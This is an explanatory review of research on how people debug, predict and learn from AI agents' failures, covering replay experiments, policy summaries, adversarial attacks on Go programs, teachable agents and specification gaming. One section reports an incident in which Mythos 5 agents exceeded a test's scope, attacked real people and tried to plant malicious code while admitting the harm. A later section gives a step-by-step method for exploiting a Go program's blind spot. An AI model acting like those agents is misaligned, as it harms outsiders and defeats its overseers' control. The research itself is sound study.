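The team then built an agent that looks ahead, so its explanations could show the future positions it predicted. In a study of 22 students, half saw these predictions and the rest saw only the agent's immediate choices. Those who saw the predictions made 48 statements that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the other group. But the students still had to work out how to use the explanations, and the researchers thought this took much of their effort.

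Khanna and colleagues tested whether the procedure helped. They recruited 65 people who had played at least ten hours of strategy games and had never taken an AI class. They assigned participants by coin toss, 33 to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game based on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops that march down two lanes and attack the enemy's bases. The game paused at two decisions, and participants looked for problems in the agent's reasoning.

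They could see part of the agent's search tree, a diagram of the moves it had considered. For each move, the diagram showed the enemy's likely reply, the position that would follow and the agent's estimated chance of winning. The researchers had chosen two decisions, and the diagram for each contained five known faults. In one fault, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the agent predicted two new troops from a building that can produce only one per round. The agent had made all ten mistakes by itself, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in early trials had rarely spotted them.

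| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a fault) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People found more faults, and their precision rose too, though the evidence for that rise is only just significant (p = 0.046). Their precision would have dropped if they had simply reported everything they saw. The precision figures are somewhat low because a second report of the same fault counted as incorrect.

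In the study by Khanna and colleagues, people who used the procedure found about three times as many faults, by average recall, as those who didn't, but they still missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Khanna and colleagues also report that users of the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio of 5.9, and odds ratios make differences look larger than probabilities do. For example, if 8% of one group and 34% of the other find a fault, the odds ratio is 5.9, but the second group is only about four times as likely to find it.

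Both groups saw the same explanations, so the explanations can't account for the difference between the groups. Nobody could have done the task without them, because all ten faults were errors in the agent's predictions, which appeared in the diagram but not in the game. The experiment therefore shows that a procedure helps people use an explanation, but not that they could find faults by watching an agent's behaviour, which is usually the only evidence available to someone watching the cleaning robot.

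It's also uncertain which part of the procedure helped. Its users answered extra questions about why the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions, which may explain some of the benefit. Those whose labels referred to the game, to arithmetic or to the agent's predictions found more faults than those who used labels such as "problem2". Labelling may have helped them see a pattern, or they may have chosen those labels because they already saw one.

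The participants also didn't have to connect the faults to the defeat. An agent can predict one troop too many and still choose the right move. To show that a fault caused a failure, someone has to remove the fault and see whether the agent still fails.

### Replaying a failure with one thing changed

An investigator can tell whether a failure came from a random move or a learned one by returning the agent to a point just before the failure and running it again. Suppose she puts the cleaning robot back in the cell beside the broken vase, with a new vase in place. If the crash was a random move, it will happen again in only 2.5% of replays. If the robot's table ranks the move into the vase highest, the crash will happen again in 92.5% of replays, because the robot follows its table 90% of the time and makes the same move by chance in a quarter of the remaining 10%. Two or three replays would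 usually be enough to identify the cause, whereas watching whole runs could take much longer.

She can then change one thing at a time. Some changes, such as switching off the random moves, take effect at once. If she adds a penalty to the reward, she has to train the robot again, because it acts on a table it has already learned. She can then see whether it still breaks the vase.

Investigators used replay after a serious incident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, with some safety filters off, and some of them acted against people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, agents running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project.

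One possible cause was that the model had mistaken a real target for part of the simulation. AISI tested this explanation in an investigation published on 23 October, which the Indian Express describes in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings* (2026). The investigators gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. In other replays, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If missing information had caused the attacks, this edit should have made them rarer, but the attack rate did not fall.

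This makes ignorance an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out a false belief. The model may have read the correction and not believed it, since it often concluded in its written reasoning that real targets were simulated. Two other results count against an honest mistake. When the investigators asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, and then attacked anyway. It also sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task.

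The replays show that clearer information about its surroundings would probably not have helped the model, though someone who had read only its explanations might have concluded that it was confused and needed clearer instructions. Asking an agent why it failed can mislead, because the reason it gives may not be what drove its behaviour.

Anthropic ran its own replays, changing the model instead of the facts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Since the situation was the same each time, much of the cause must lie in the model. But the other models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had produced, so the comparison doesn't show how often they would have got into that situation on their own. Finding out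 what first led Mythos 5 towards the attack would require replays from earlier in the run.

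## Predicting the agent after seeing it fail

Replays can help the owner of the cleaning robot find out why it broke one vase, but she also needs to know where it will break the next one. Suppose the robot works in ten rooms and fails only in the one with glass vases, because its sensor can't detect glass. If she knows this, she can watch it only in that room, but if all she knows is that it fails in one room out of ten, she has to watch it in all ten or accept the breakages.

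So an accurate mental model has to separate situations where the agent will fail from those where it will succeed. It also has to change when the agent changes. A new version of the robot might detect glass but knock over plants, and if she still followed her old rule, she would go to the wrong room.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found that people who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities better. The estimates may not have helped them win, since good players may also be good at judging their partners. An experiment in which researchers control the agent's errors gives clearer evidence.

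### Errors that follow a simple rule

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) ran such an experiment as a game about an assembly line. An AI adviser called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. The player could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't use any skill at spotting defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

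If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting pays on average only when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, } p > 0.8$$

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about one kind of object, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One player took about 45 rounds to work this out. She first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. After another mistake on a red one, she realised that colour didn't matter.

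Each condition had 25 players. Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as "red squares and small circles", instead of one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

Irregular errors were the hardest to learn. When Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects covered by the rule and on no others, players improved with practice, and the share who made the best choice approached 100%. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, that share stayed close to 50%.

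The payoffs may explain some of this. In the last condition, accepting Marvin's label for an object outside the rule earned an average of $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Even a player who understood the rule perfectly had little to gain from using it and still occasionally lost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who tried and failed, so the success rates may be too high.

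A robot that explores makes irregular errors of this kind, so its owner would probably learn its weak spots faster by watching it with the random moves switched off. But the participants in this experiment did not watch a learning agent, and research on the question is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### From one answer to other questions

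Marvin's objects had only a few features, but people can ask a language model anything, so they have to guess from a few answers what else it can do. To study these guesses, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

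For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when it would. Given one pair where expectations changed and one where they didn't, BERT picked the right pair about 81% of the time. A simple predictor that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changes their expectations 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

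These habits may work well for judging other people, but language models can have unusual gaps in ability. One model, Llama-2 70B, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

A more capable model can therefore make more mistakes in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The second model's user sees it solve advanced problems and gives it all three kinds of problems. If these are evenly split, the model gets a third of them wrong.

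To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their results matched people's expectations. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the probability that a person gives it of being right. The score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The researchers averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily. Each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With that threshold at 50%, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). At 99%, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca scored best (0.392).

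The reversal is weaker than it sounds. At 99%, $\alpha$ is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. The estimates also come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and use BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. All eight models are now old, so their ranking is of historical interest. The more useful result is that, more often than not, people expected each model to succeed on questions where it failed.

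### Choosing which episodes to show

People could predict an agent's behaviour more accurately if they saw better-chosen examples of it. A policy summary is a short set of clips or situations chosen to show how an agent behaves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some methods that show sequences of behaviour and others that pick out single critical states.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments when the agent's decision matters most. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's values for its best and worst actions:

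$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot is next to a vase, with the exit three moves away through the vase or five moves away around it. Going around is worth $0.95^4$, about 0.81, and smashing the vase is worth $0.95^2 - 1$, about -0.10, so the importance is 0.91. On open floor five moves from the exit, even a step in the wrong direction lowers the value by only about 0.08, so the summary will show the robot at the vase.

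In the experiment, the program ran 50 simulations of an agent playing a version of Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each. People who watched these clips were better at choosing the stronger agent than people who watched random clips or the first few clips. A version of the program that avoided similar clips worked even better.

But the importance score comes from the agent's own values, so it can miss the faults people most need to see. If the designer forgot the penalty for breaking a vase, the robot values the route through the vase at 0.90 and every alternative at about 0.81. The importance drops to 0.09, about the same as on open floor, so the summary may leave out the crash.

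Highlights can also mislead people comparing two agents. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, showed people three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points per game, roughly twice as many as either of the others. People who watched highlights still struggled to identify it, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs as if it couldn't decide where to go.

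Their alternative shows both agents in the same situation:

1. One agent plays, and at each step the program checks what the other would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps.
3. The program compares the positions that the two agents reach, using both agents' value estimates.
4. It then returns to the point where they split and continues the game.
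5. The summary shows the five disagreements that led to the largest differences in value.

In a study of 74 people, those who saw disagreements were significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three comparisons. In a second study, 45 people had to say what different driving agents prioritized, such as speed or distance from other cars. Seeing disagreements helped significantly with one pair of agents but not the other.

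A summary that shows only failures can be just as misleading. If one robot breaks a vase in 1% of its runs and another in 40%, showing only the runs with broken vases makes them look the same. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with three other Frogger agents. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another was too cautious around cars and averaged level 2.0. The third had such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river.

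The researchers analysed the answers of 77 people who had watched different kinds of summary. One kind showed only moments when an agent's value estimate hit a low point, which often happened when it was playing badly. People who saw these clips underestimated the best agent and thought all three agents had similar problems. Their view of how far the agents could get relative to one another was 0.51 away from the truth, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). When half the clips showed low points and half showed high points, the distance was 0.10.

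For the overcautious agent, clips of low points gave people a more accurate idea of how far it could get than clips of high points did, so removing the failures would not have solved the problem. People need to see failures and have some idea of how common they are.

Written summaries leave less for people to interpret than videos do. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model read descriptions of 50 episodes and summarise the agent's habits. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to video highlights. But when they had to choose which of three videos showed the agent described in a summary, readers did not do significantly better than viewers. For one of the three agents, readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

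### Noticing what an update has changed

An accurate mental model can become harmful after an update. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 20% of cases, all of the same kind, and its user has learned to check those and catches every mistake. An update cuts the error rate to 10%, but the errors are now all in cases the user has learned to trust, so the user misses them. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier work, in which more accurate updates made people and AI perform worse together for this reason. They recommend updates that avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

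The user may also have caused the change, by correcting the agent. Solomon and colleagues tested whether people can tell if their corrections have helped. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava. Blue balls were worth 4 points and green ones 2, red ones cost 2 and lava cost 3, and each step cost 0.1. In each of five rounds, participants marked the moves they disagreed with and gave better ones. The program then proposed an updated agent, and participants learned about the update in one of four ways:

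- **Notice only:** they read that the agent had changed, and the program adopted the update automatically.
- **Same board:** they saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- **Random board:** they saw both agents on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Largest contrast:** they saw both agents on a board where their scores differed most.

Everyone who saw a comparison then chose which agent to keep. Researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score across all 18 boards.

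When an update was harmful, the largest-contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time and the same-board group 42.0% (p = 0.0002). People who saw only the original board therefore accepted 58% of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

The same board was better for the narrower question of whether the agent had improved on that board. For helpful updates, 89.8% of the same-board group's choices were correct by this measure, compared with 77.7% in the largest-contrast group. This makes sense because the same-board group had just watched both agents on that board and didn't have to generalise. For harmful updates, there was no reliable difference between the groups.

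Judging updates on the original board also makes them look better than they are. The program chose each update because it matched the participant's corrections, and those corrections came from boards like this one. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average score across all the boards.

The experiment made the changes easier to see than they might be in practice. After each round, the program picked from six ready-made policies with clearly different priorities, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava, rather than training a new agent. An ordinary update to a learning agent might change its behaviour much less. The program also used the true scoring rule to find the board with the largest contrast. Without that rule, a developer would need a substitute such as the agents' own value estimates.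 Each person made up to five choices, which the analysis seems to treat as independent, so the p-value is probably too low.

Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them more. Overall satisfaction was similar in the same-board and largest-contrast groups (4.98 and 4.90 out of 7). The same-board group rated its display higher for showing the effect of their feedback.

### Does seeing errors put people off?

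Seeing an agent fail may also make people less willing to use it, even when it is still better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People may likewise be more willing to use agents they can correct, although adjusting a forecast is much simpler than training an agent.

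Some of the newer results also suggest that people give errors a lot of weight. In Vafa and colleagues' study, wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right answers did, but people still expected too much of the models on the questions the models got wrong. In the update experiment, people in the same-board group kept most of the harmful updates, which is the opposite of what aversion would predict.

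Rejecting an agent can also be sensible. When Marvin mislabeled 70% of small circles, accepting its label for a small circle lost the player 10 cents on average. A player who always pressed "compute" for small circles would sometimes reject a correct label and might look biased against Marvin, but would earn more. To show aversion, researchers have to find people rejecting advice in cases where accepting it would pay.

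The update experiment ended with a test of this kind. Participants chose whether they or their trained agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-contrast group chose the agent most often, although its lead over the same-board and notice-only groups was not quite significant (p = 0.068 and 0.078). Within that group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who chose to play (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. Seeing the agents where they differed most didn't discourage people from using one, and it seems to have helped them recognise when theirs was good enough.

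## Getting better at the task by watching or teaching an agent

People may also get better at a task by seeing an agent fail at it. The evidence comes mainly from people who studied a Go program's blunders and from students who taught software and then saw it fail a quiz.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for situations in which KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, fails to predict a capture. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second agent, the adversary, only against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that opponent rather than to play well in general. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies while planning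 moves.

The first adversary won on a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for KataGo to beat any human player. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

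The adversary is a weak player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. Anyone who copied its general style would play worse, so the useful thing to learn from its games is where KataGo goes wrong.

### Beating the program without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available at the time on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it a handicap of nine extra stones.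 A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He won six of nine games against another program, Leela Zero, when it examined about 4,000 positions per move, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000. Other people have since used the same weakness to beat several more programs.

The attack has four parts:

1. Build a small group where the program is likely to surround it.
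2. Lure the program into completing a ring around that group.
3. Surround the ring from the outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger, while holding enough of the rest of the board to win.

Pelrine had to recognise the kind of position that programs misjudge and know how to steer a game towards it. Memorising a sequence of moves was not enough, because each opponent replied differently. In his win against KataGo searching 100,000 positions per move, he had set up the inner group by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

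He did not need to know why the network made the mistake. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network may judge a group's safety with a local method that fails on large rings. Vulnerable rings of that size probably arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to push the network toward a better method.

The trick is a poor way to improve against people, because human opponents seldom build such rings and even novices can quickly learn to defend them. Pelrine learned something about the agents that he could apply to programs he had not studied. Nobody measured whether his play against people improved, and there is little reason to expect that it did. Go professionals did improve after AlphaGo, but they mainly studied strong moves.

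Pelrine's results also don't show how much a typical player would learn. He was an expert who had helped analyse the attack, and the records showed him both the failure and how to cause it.

### Defences, and an attack that people could not copy

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. A version trained this way won all 50 test games against the original adversary while examining only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, which now examined about 4,000 positions per move.

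*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The table shows how often each defended program, examining 65,536 positions per move, lost to an adversary trained to beat it.

| Defence | Games lost |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions chosen by people | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

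All of these losses involved rings. The programs learned to beat the adversaries they trained against but lost to variants with a ring of a different size or shape. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The result for the new type of network suggests that the weakness does not come from KataGo's network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

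Pelrine also tried to copy the newer attacks. One that used an especially large ring worked on his third attempt against a defended KataGo that searched about 4,000 positions per move. Another took him more than 20 attempts with the search set to 512 positions per move.

Pelrine also understood an attack that did not involve a ring, but he had less success with it. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rules against repeating a position then stop it from recapturing. The adversary won this way in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Pelrine made the attack work when KataGo barely looked ahead, but he failed repeatedly when it searched 256 or 512 positions. The attack works only if KataGo rates giving up the stones as worthwhile but doesn't search the move enough to detect the danger. To set this up, a player has to balance KataGo's ratings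 of moves all over the board, which the adversary could probably do much more precisely than a person.

### Teaching Betty

If people can learn about an agent from its failures, they might also learn about a subject from the failures of an agent they have taught. A teachable agent is educational software that a student instructs in order to learn the subject. One of the best known is Betty's Brain, in which middle-school students teach science to a character called Betty. *Teachable Agent* (2015) divides the work into three phases:

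1. The student reads about a topic and draws a map of causes and effects, such as "burning fossil fuels increases carbon dioxide".
2. The student asks Betty questions, which the program answers by following the links in the map.
3. Betty takes a quiz, and the student sees which answers were wrong.

The student then looks for the mistake, corrects the map and tries again. *Analyzing Adaptive Scaffolds that Help Students Develop Self-Regulated Learning Behaviors* (2022) describes how students can ask for an explanation of any quiz answer, which highlights the links behind it.

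Suppose a student correctly draws a link showing that burning fuel increases carbon dioxide, but draws another showing that carbon dioxide *decreases* the heat trapped in the air. On the quiz, Betty has to say what happens to the trapped heat when people burn more fuel, and she wrongly answers that it falls. The explanation highlights just those two links, so the student has only two to check for the mistake.

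A correct answer is less informative. If the student had marked both links as decreases, the mistakes would have cancelled out. More fuel would mean less carbon dioxide, less carbon dioxide would mean more trapped heat, and Betty would pass with every link in the map wrong. A question about carbon dioxide alone would expose the mistake.

Betty's failures are useful because they come from the student's own map. An agent might break a vase because it moved at random or had too little training, but if Betty gets a question wrong, the student drew a link wrongly or left one out. So when students learn what was wrong with their instructions, they also learn about the subject.

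SimStudent, which teaches skills such as solving equations, is closer to human-in-the-loop training because the agent learns general rules from examples. The student sets a problem and the agent attempts a step. The student says whether the step is right and demonstrates the correct one if the agent gets stuck. A quiz then shows which kinds of problem the agent still can't solve. According to *Curiosity Notebook* (2021), SimStudent helped people learn procedures but not concepts. This seems plausible, since someone can correct a step without being able to explain why the rule works.

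*Curiosity Notebook* also describes an experiment in which high-school students who taught an agent and then watched it compete against other agents learned more than students who taught an agent and then competed themselves. The watchers saw both right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show which kind helped.

### The protégé effect

Having a pupil may itself help students learn more. *Natural Language Communication with a Teachable Agent* (2022) describes the protégé effect, the tendency to put more effort into learning for another's benefit than for one's own.

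In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) gave two groups of eighth-graders the same Betty's Brain software. One group believed they were teaching an agent, and the other believed they were learning for themselves. Students who thought they were teaching spent more time on activities such as reading and also learned more, especially if they had been low achievers. The software could reveal mistakes in both groups' maps, so access to failures can't explain the difference.

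Failures may still have played a part, because the two groups could have responded to them differently. In a second study, fifth-graders who were teaching an agent were more likely to acknowledge errors and discuss their causes. Chase and colleagues suggest that the agent protects children's egos, since a wrong answer seems to be Betty's mistake and not theirs. This fits Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's view that people tune out their own failures but can learn from other people's.

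Students can learn by teaching without seeing a pupil fail. To prepare an explanation, they have to organize the material, and they may notice a gap before anyone asks a question. *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which university students taught what they had heard in a lecture in one of three ways. Making a video worked best, apparently because explaining face to face was stressful. The students who made videos had no pupil whose mistakes they could learn from. Comparing teaching with studying alone therefore does not separate the effects of effort, explanation and a pupil's failures.

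### Teaching a language model

Older teachable agents rely on maps, menus and rules that someone has to prepare for each subject. A language model can play the pupil in ordinary conversation about almost any subject, and researchers have tested this in several.

In *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), Jin, Lin and colleagues taught music theory to Chinese university students over two days. The students then spent an hour analysing a movement of a Mozart piano sonata. Sixteen did so while talking with Chat Melody, a version of GPT-4 that played a novice, and twelve worked alone with the course materials. Chat Melody asked questions, such as which chord a set of notes formed, and gave no direct answers.

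The Chat Melody group's average score rose from 48.6 before the lessons to 57.3 afterwards, while the comparison group's fell from 51.9 to 50.1. After adjusting for the earlier scores, Jin and colleagues report a gap of 12.7 points (p < 0.001). That adjustment looks too large, because given the spread of scores they report, a standard correction could have widened the raw gap of 7.2 points to no more than about 9.7. Four of the sixteen students in the comparison group also dropped out, which may have changed that group's average.

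The study offers only weak evidence about unaided skill, because Jin and colleagues describe the hour of analysis as part of the final test, and students may have had Chat Melody's help with some of it. The study also doesn't show that a pupil's failures helped, because Chat Melody's questions could have guided students much as a tutor's would. Students who used Chat Melody reported less mental effort than the other group, which makes the protégé effect a less likely explanation, though people can work harder at something without finding it more tiring.

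Uchida and colleagues studied vocabulary learning with ten university students. Students saw an English sentence that misused a word they didn't know well. They corrected it, then spent three minutes explaining the correction to GPT-4o, which played a beginner and asked questions. Each student also learned other words without the language model. The researchers tested the students' memory immediately, after three days and after seven days, using a different set of ten words each time.

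Students generally remembered more of the words they had taught, particularly in the two later tests. Those later tests make the results more relevant to lasting skill than the music study's. But there were only ten students and each word was worth 10 percentage points, so a few lucky guesses could have noticeably changed the results. One student scored 60 points lower after teaching than after studying without the model, and found the teaching stressful. Several others complained that the model kept asking the same questions.

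*Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader et al., 2025) compared teaching an AI with being taught by one. Thirty-six computer science students taught one topic to GPT-4o, which acted as an ignorant pupil, and were tutored by it on another, spending at least 25 minutes on each. Of the 31 who completed the surveys, 10 rated teaching higher, 14 rated being tutored higher and 7 rated them equally. The difference was not significant.

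Students wrote fewer but longer messages when they taught. They acknowledged the limits of their knowledge in about 10% of messages to the pupil, compared with 24% of messages to the tutor. This is some evidence against the idea that teaching makes people notice gaps in their understanding. However, a language model classified the messages, and it could detect only doubts that students wrote down. People may notice a gap while teaching but not mention it, because teachers are supposed to know the answer.

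Arun and colleagues could not tell which method taught people more from a final quiz with ten questions on each topic. The students had already covered both topics in class. They also always taught first and were tutored second, so even a clear difference in scores might have come from the order.

### An agent that already knows the answer

A language model that plays a novice still has an expert's knowledge. If it gives a perfect explanation halfway through the lesson, the student has no gap to find and may start copying instead of explaining. The agent may also answer correctly after a poor explanation, and the student may wrongly conclude that the explanation worked.

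In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this problem in programming lessons. Students who taught ChatGPT gained knowledge and wrote clearer code, but they improved little at correcting errors. Chen and colleagues think this was because ChatGPT usually wrote correct code, which left students with few bugs to fix. If they are right, an agent's failures matter most for learning to find and fix mistakes, while explaining things to the agent is enough to improve other skills. They did not compare ChatGPT with an agent that made more mistakes, which would have tested this explanation.

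Instructing a language model to "act like a beginner" changes the style of its responses but does not remove its knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the knowledge itself. Using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model towards plausible wrong answers on the topics to be removed, while preserving its performance on other questions.

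The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 75% after it had "unlearned" 10% of the questions on the chosen topics, and to below 50% after it had unlearned 40% or more. The researchers could therefore roughly control how weak the pupil was.

The pupil must also be able to improve, or students would get no sign that their teaching worked. In Song and colleagues' system, the pupil is a weakened model that answers a question and explains its choice, and a second model judges the answer. If the answer is poor, a third model acts as a coach and explains the mistake. The program trains the pupil on that conversation and lets it try again. This restored only some of the lost accuracy, and the shortfall was larger when the pupil had unlearned more.

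No people took part in that teaching loop, so it shows that an artificial coach can improve the pupil but not that a human teacher would learn anything. The pupil's mistakes may also differ from a real beginner's. A beginner who thinks that Python counts list items from one will make the same mistake repeatedly, so a teacher can work out the misconception. A model trained to give assorted wrong answers may have no consistent misconception to find.

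### Worked examples that contain mistakes

Students can also study mistakes without an agent. A worked example shows each step of a solution, and an erroneous example includes a wrong step for the student to find or explain. Uchida and colleagues' vocabulary lessons used erroneous examples, in the form of sentences into which GPT-4o had deliberately put errors.

Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, compared studying only correct solutions to probability problems with studying a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture helped students who already knew the subject fairly well solve unfamiliar problems. Students with little prior knowledge did better with only correct solutions. Marking the errors helped beginners cope with incorrect solutions, while more knowledgeable students could find the errors themselves.

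The benefit can take time to appear. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015), middle-school students practised decimals either by explaining and correcting errors or by solving problems with feedback. The groups did about equally well straight after the lessons, but the students who had worked on errors did better on a test a week later. The two groups did different exercises, so the gain may have come from the explaining rather than the errors.

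Große and Renkl's comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of failure because it varied whether the solutions were right or wrong. An equivalent test with agents would have people teach or watch either a weak agent or a strong one. Arun and colleagues cite work by Uresti (2000) indicating that a weak agent may lead to larger gains. But people teaching a weak agent also have more to explain, so those gains may not come from seeing it fail.

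None of these experiments had some people watch a reinforcement learning agent fail and others watch one succeed, and then tested both groups on the task. If the results for worked examples carry over, watching failures would mainly help people who already know the task well enough to spot the bad move. A beginner who watches a robot get stuck in a corner sees only that the run went badly, and would probably need someone to point out the turn that led there.

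## Correcting one's own instructions after a failure

If the owner of the cleaning robot forgot to penalise broken vases, she has to realise the mistake was hers and write a new reward, which may also have a gap.

### Meeting the letter of the reward

Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer intended. They had collected about 60 examples.

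In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Turning the block upside down also raises that face, so the arm flipped the block over and never stacked it. In Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, and to help it learn they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

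A failure like this may reveal only part of what is missing from the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the Lego reward needed at least two more conditions: the red block must be the right way up, and it must line up with the top of the blue one. The flipped block reveals only the first. If the designer added only that condition, an arm could still earn the reward by putting the red block on some other object, and the designer would need another failure to discover the second.

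### Gaps that weaker agents leave alone

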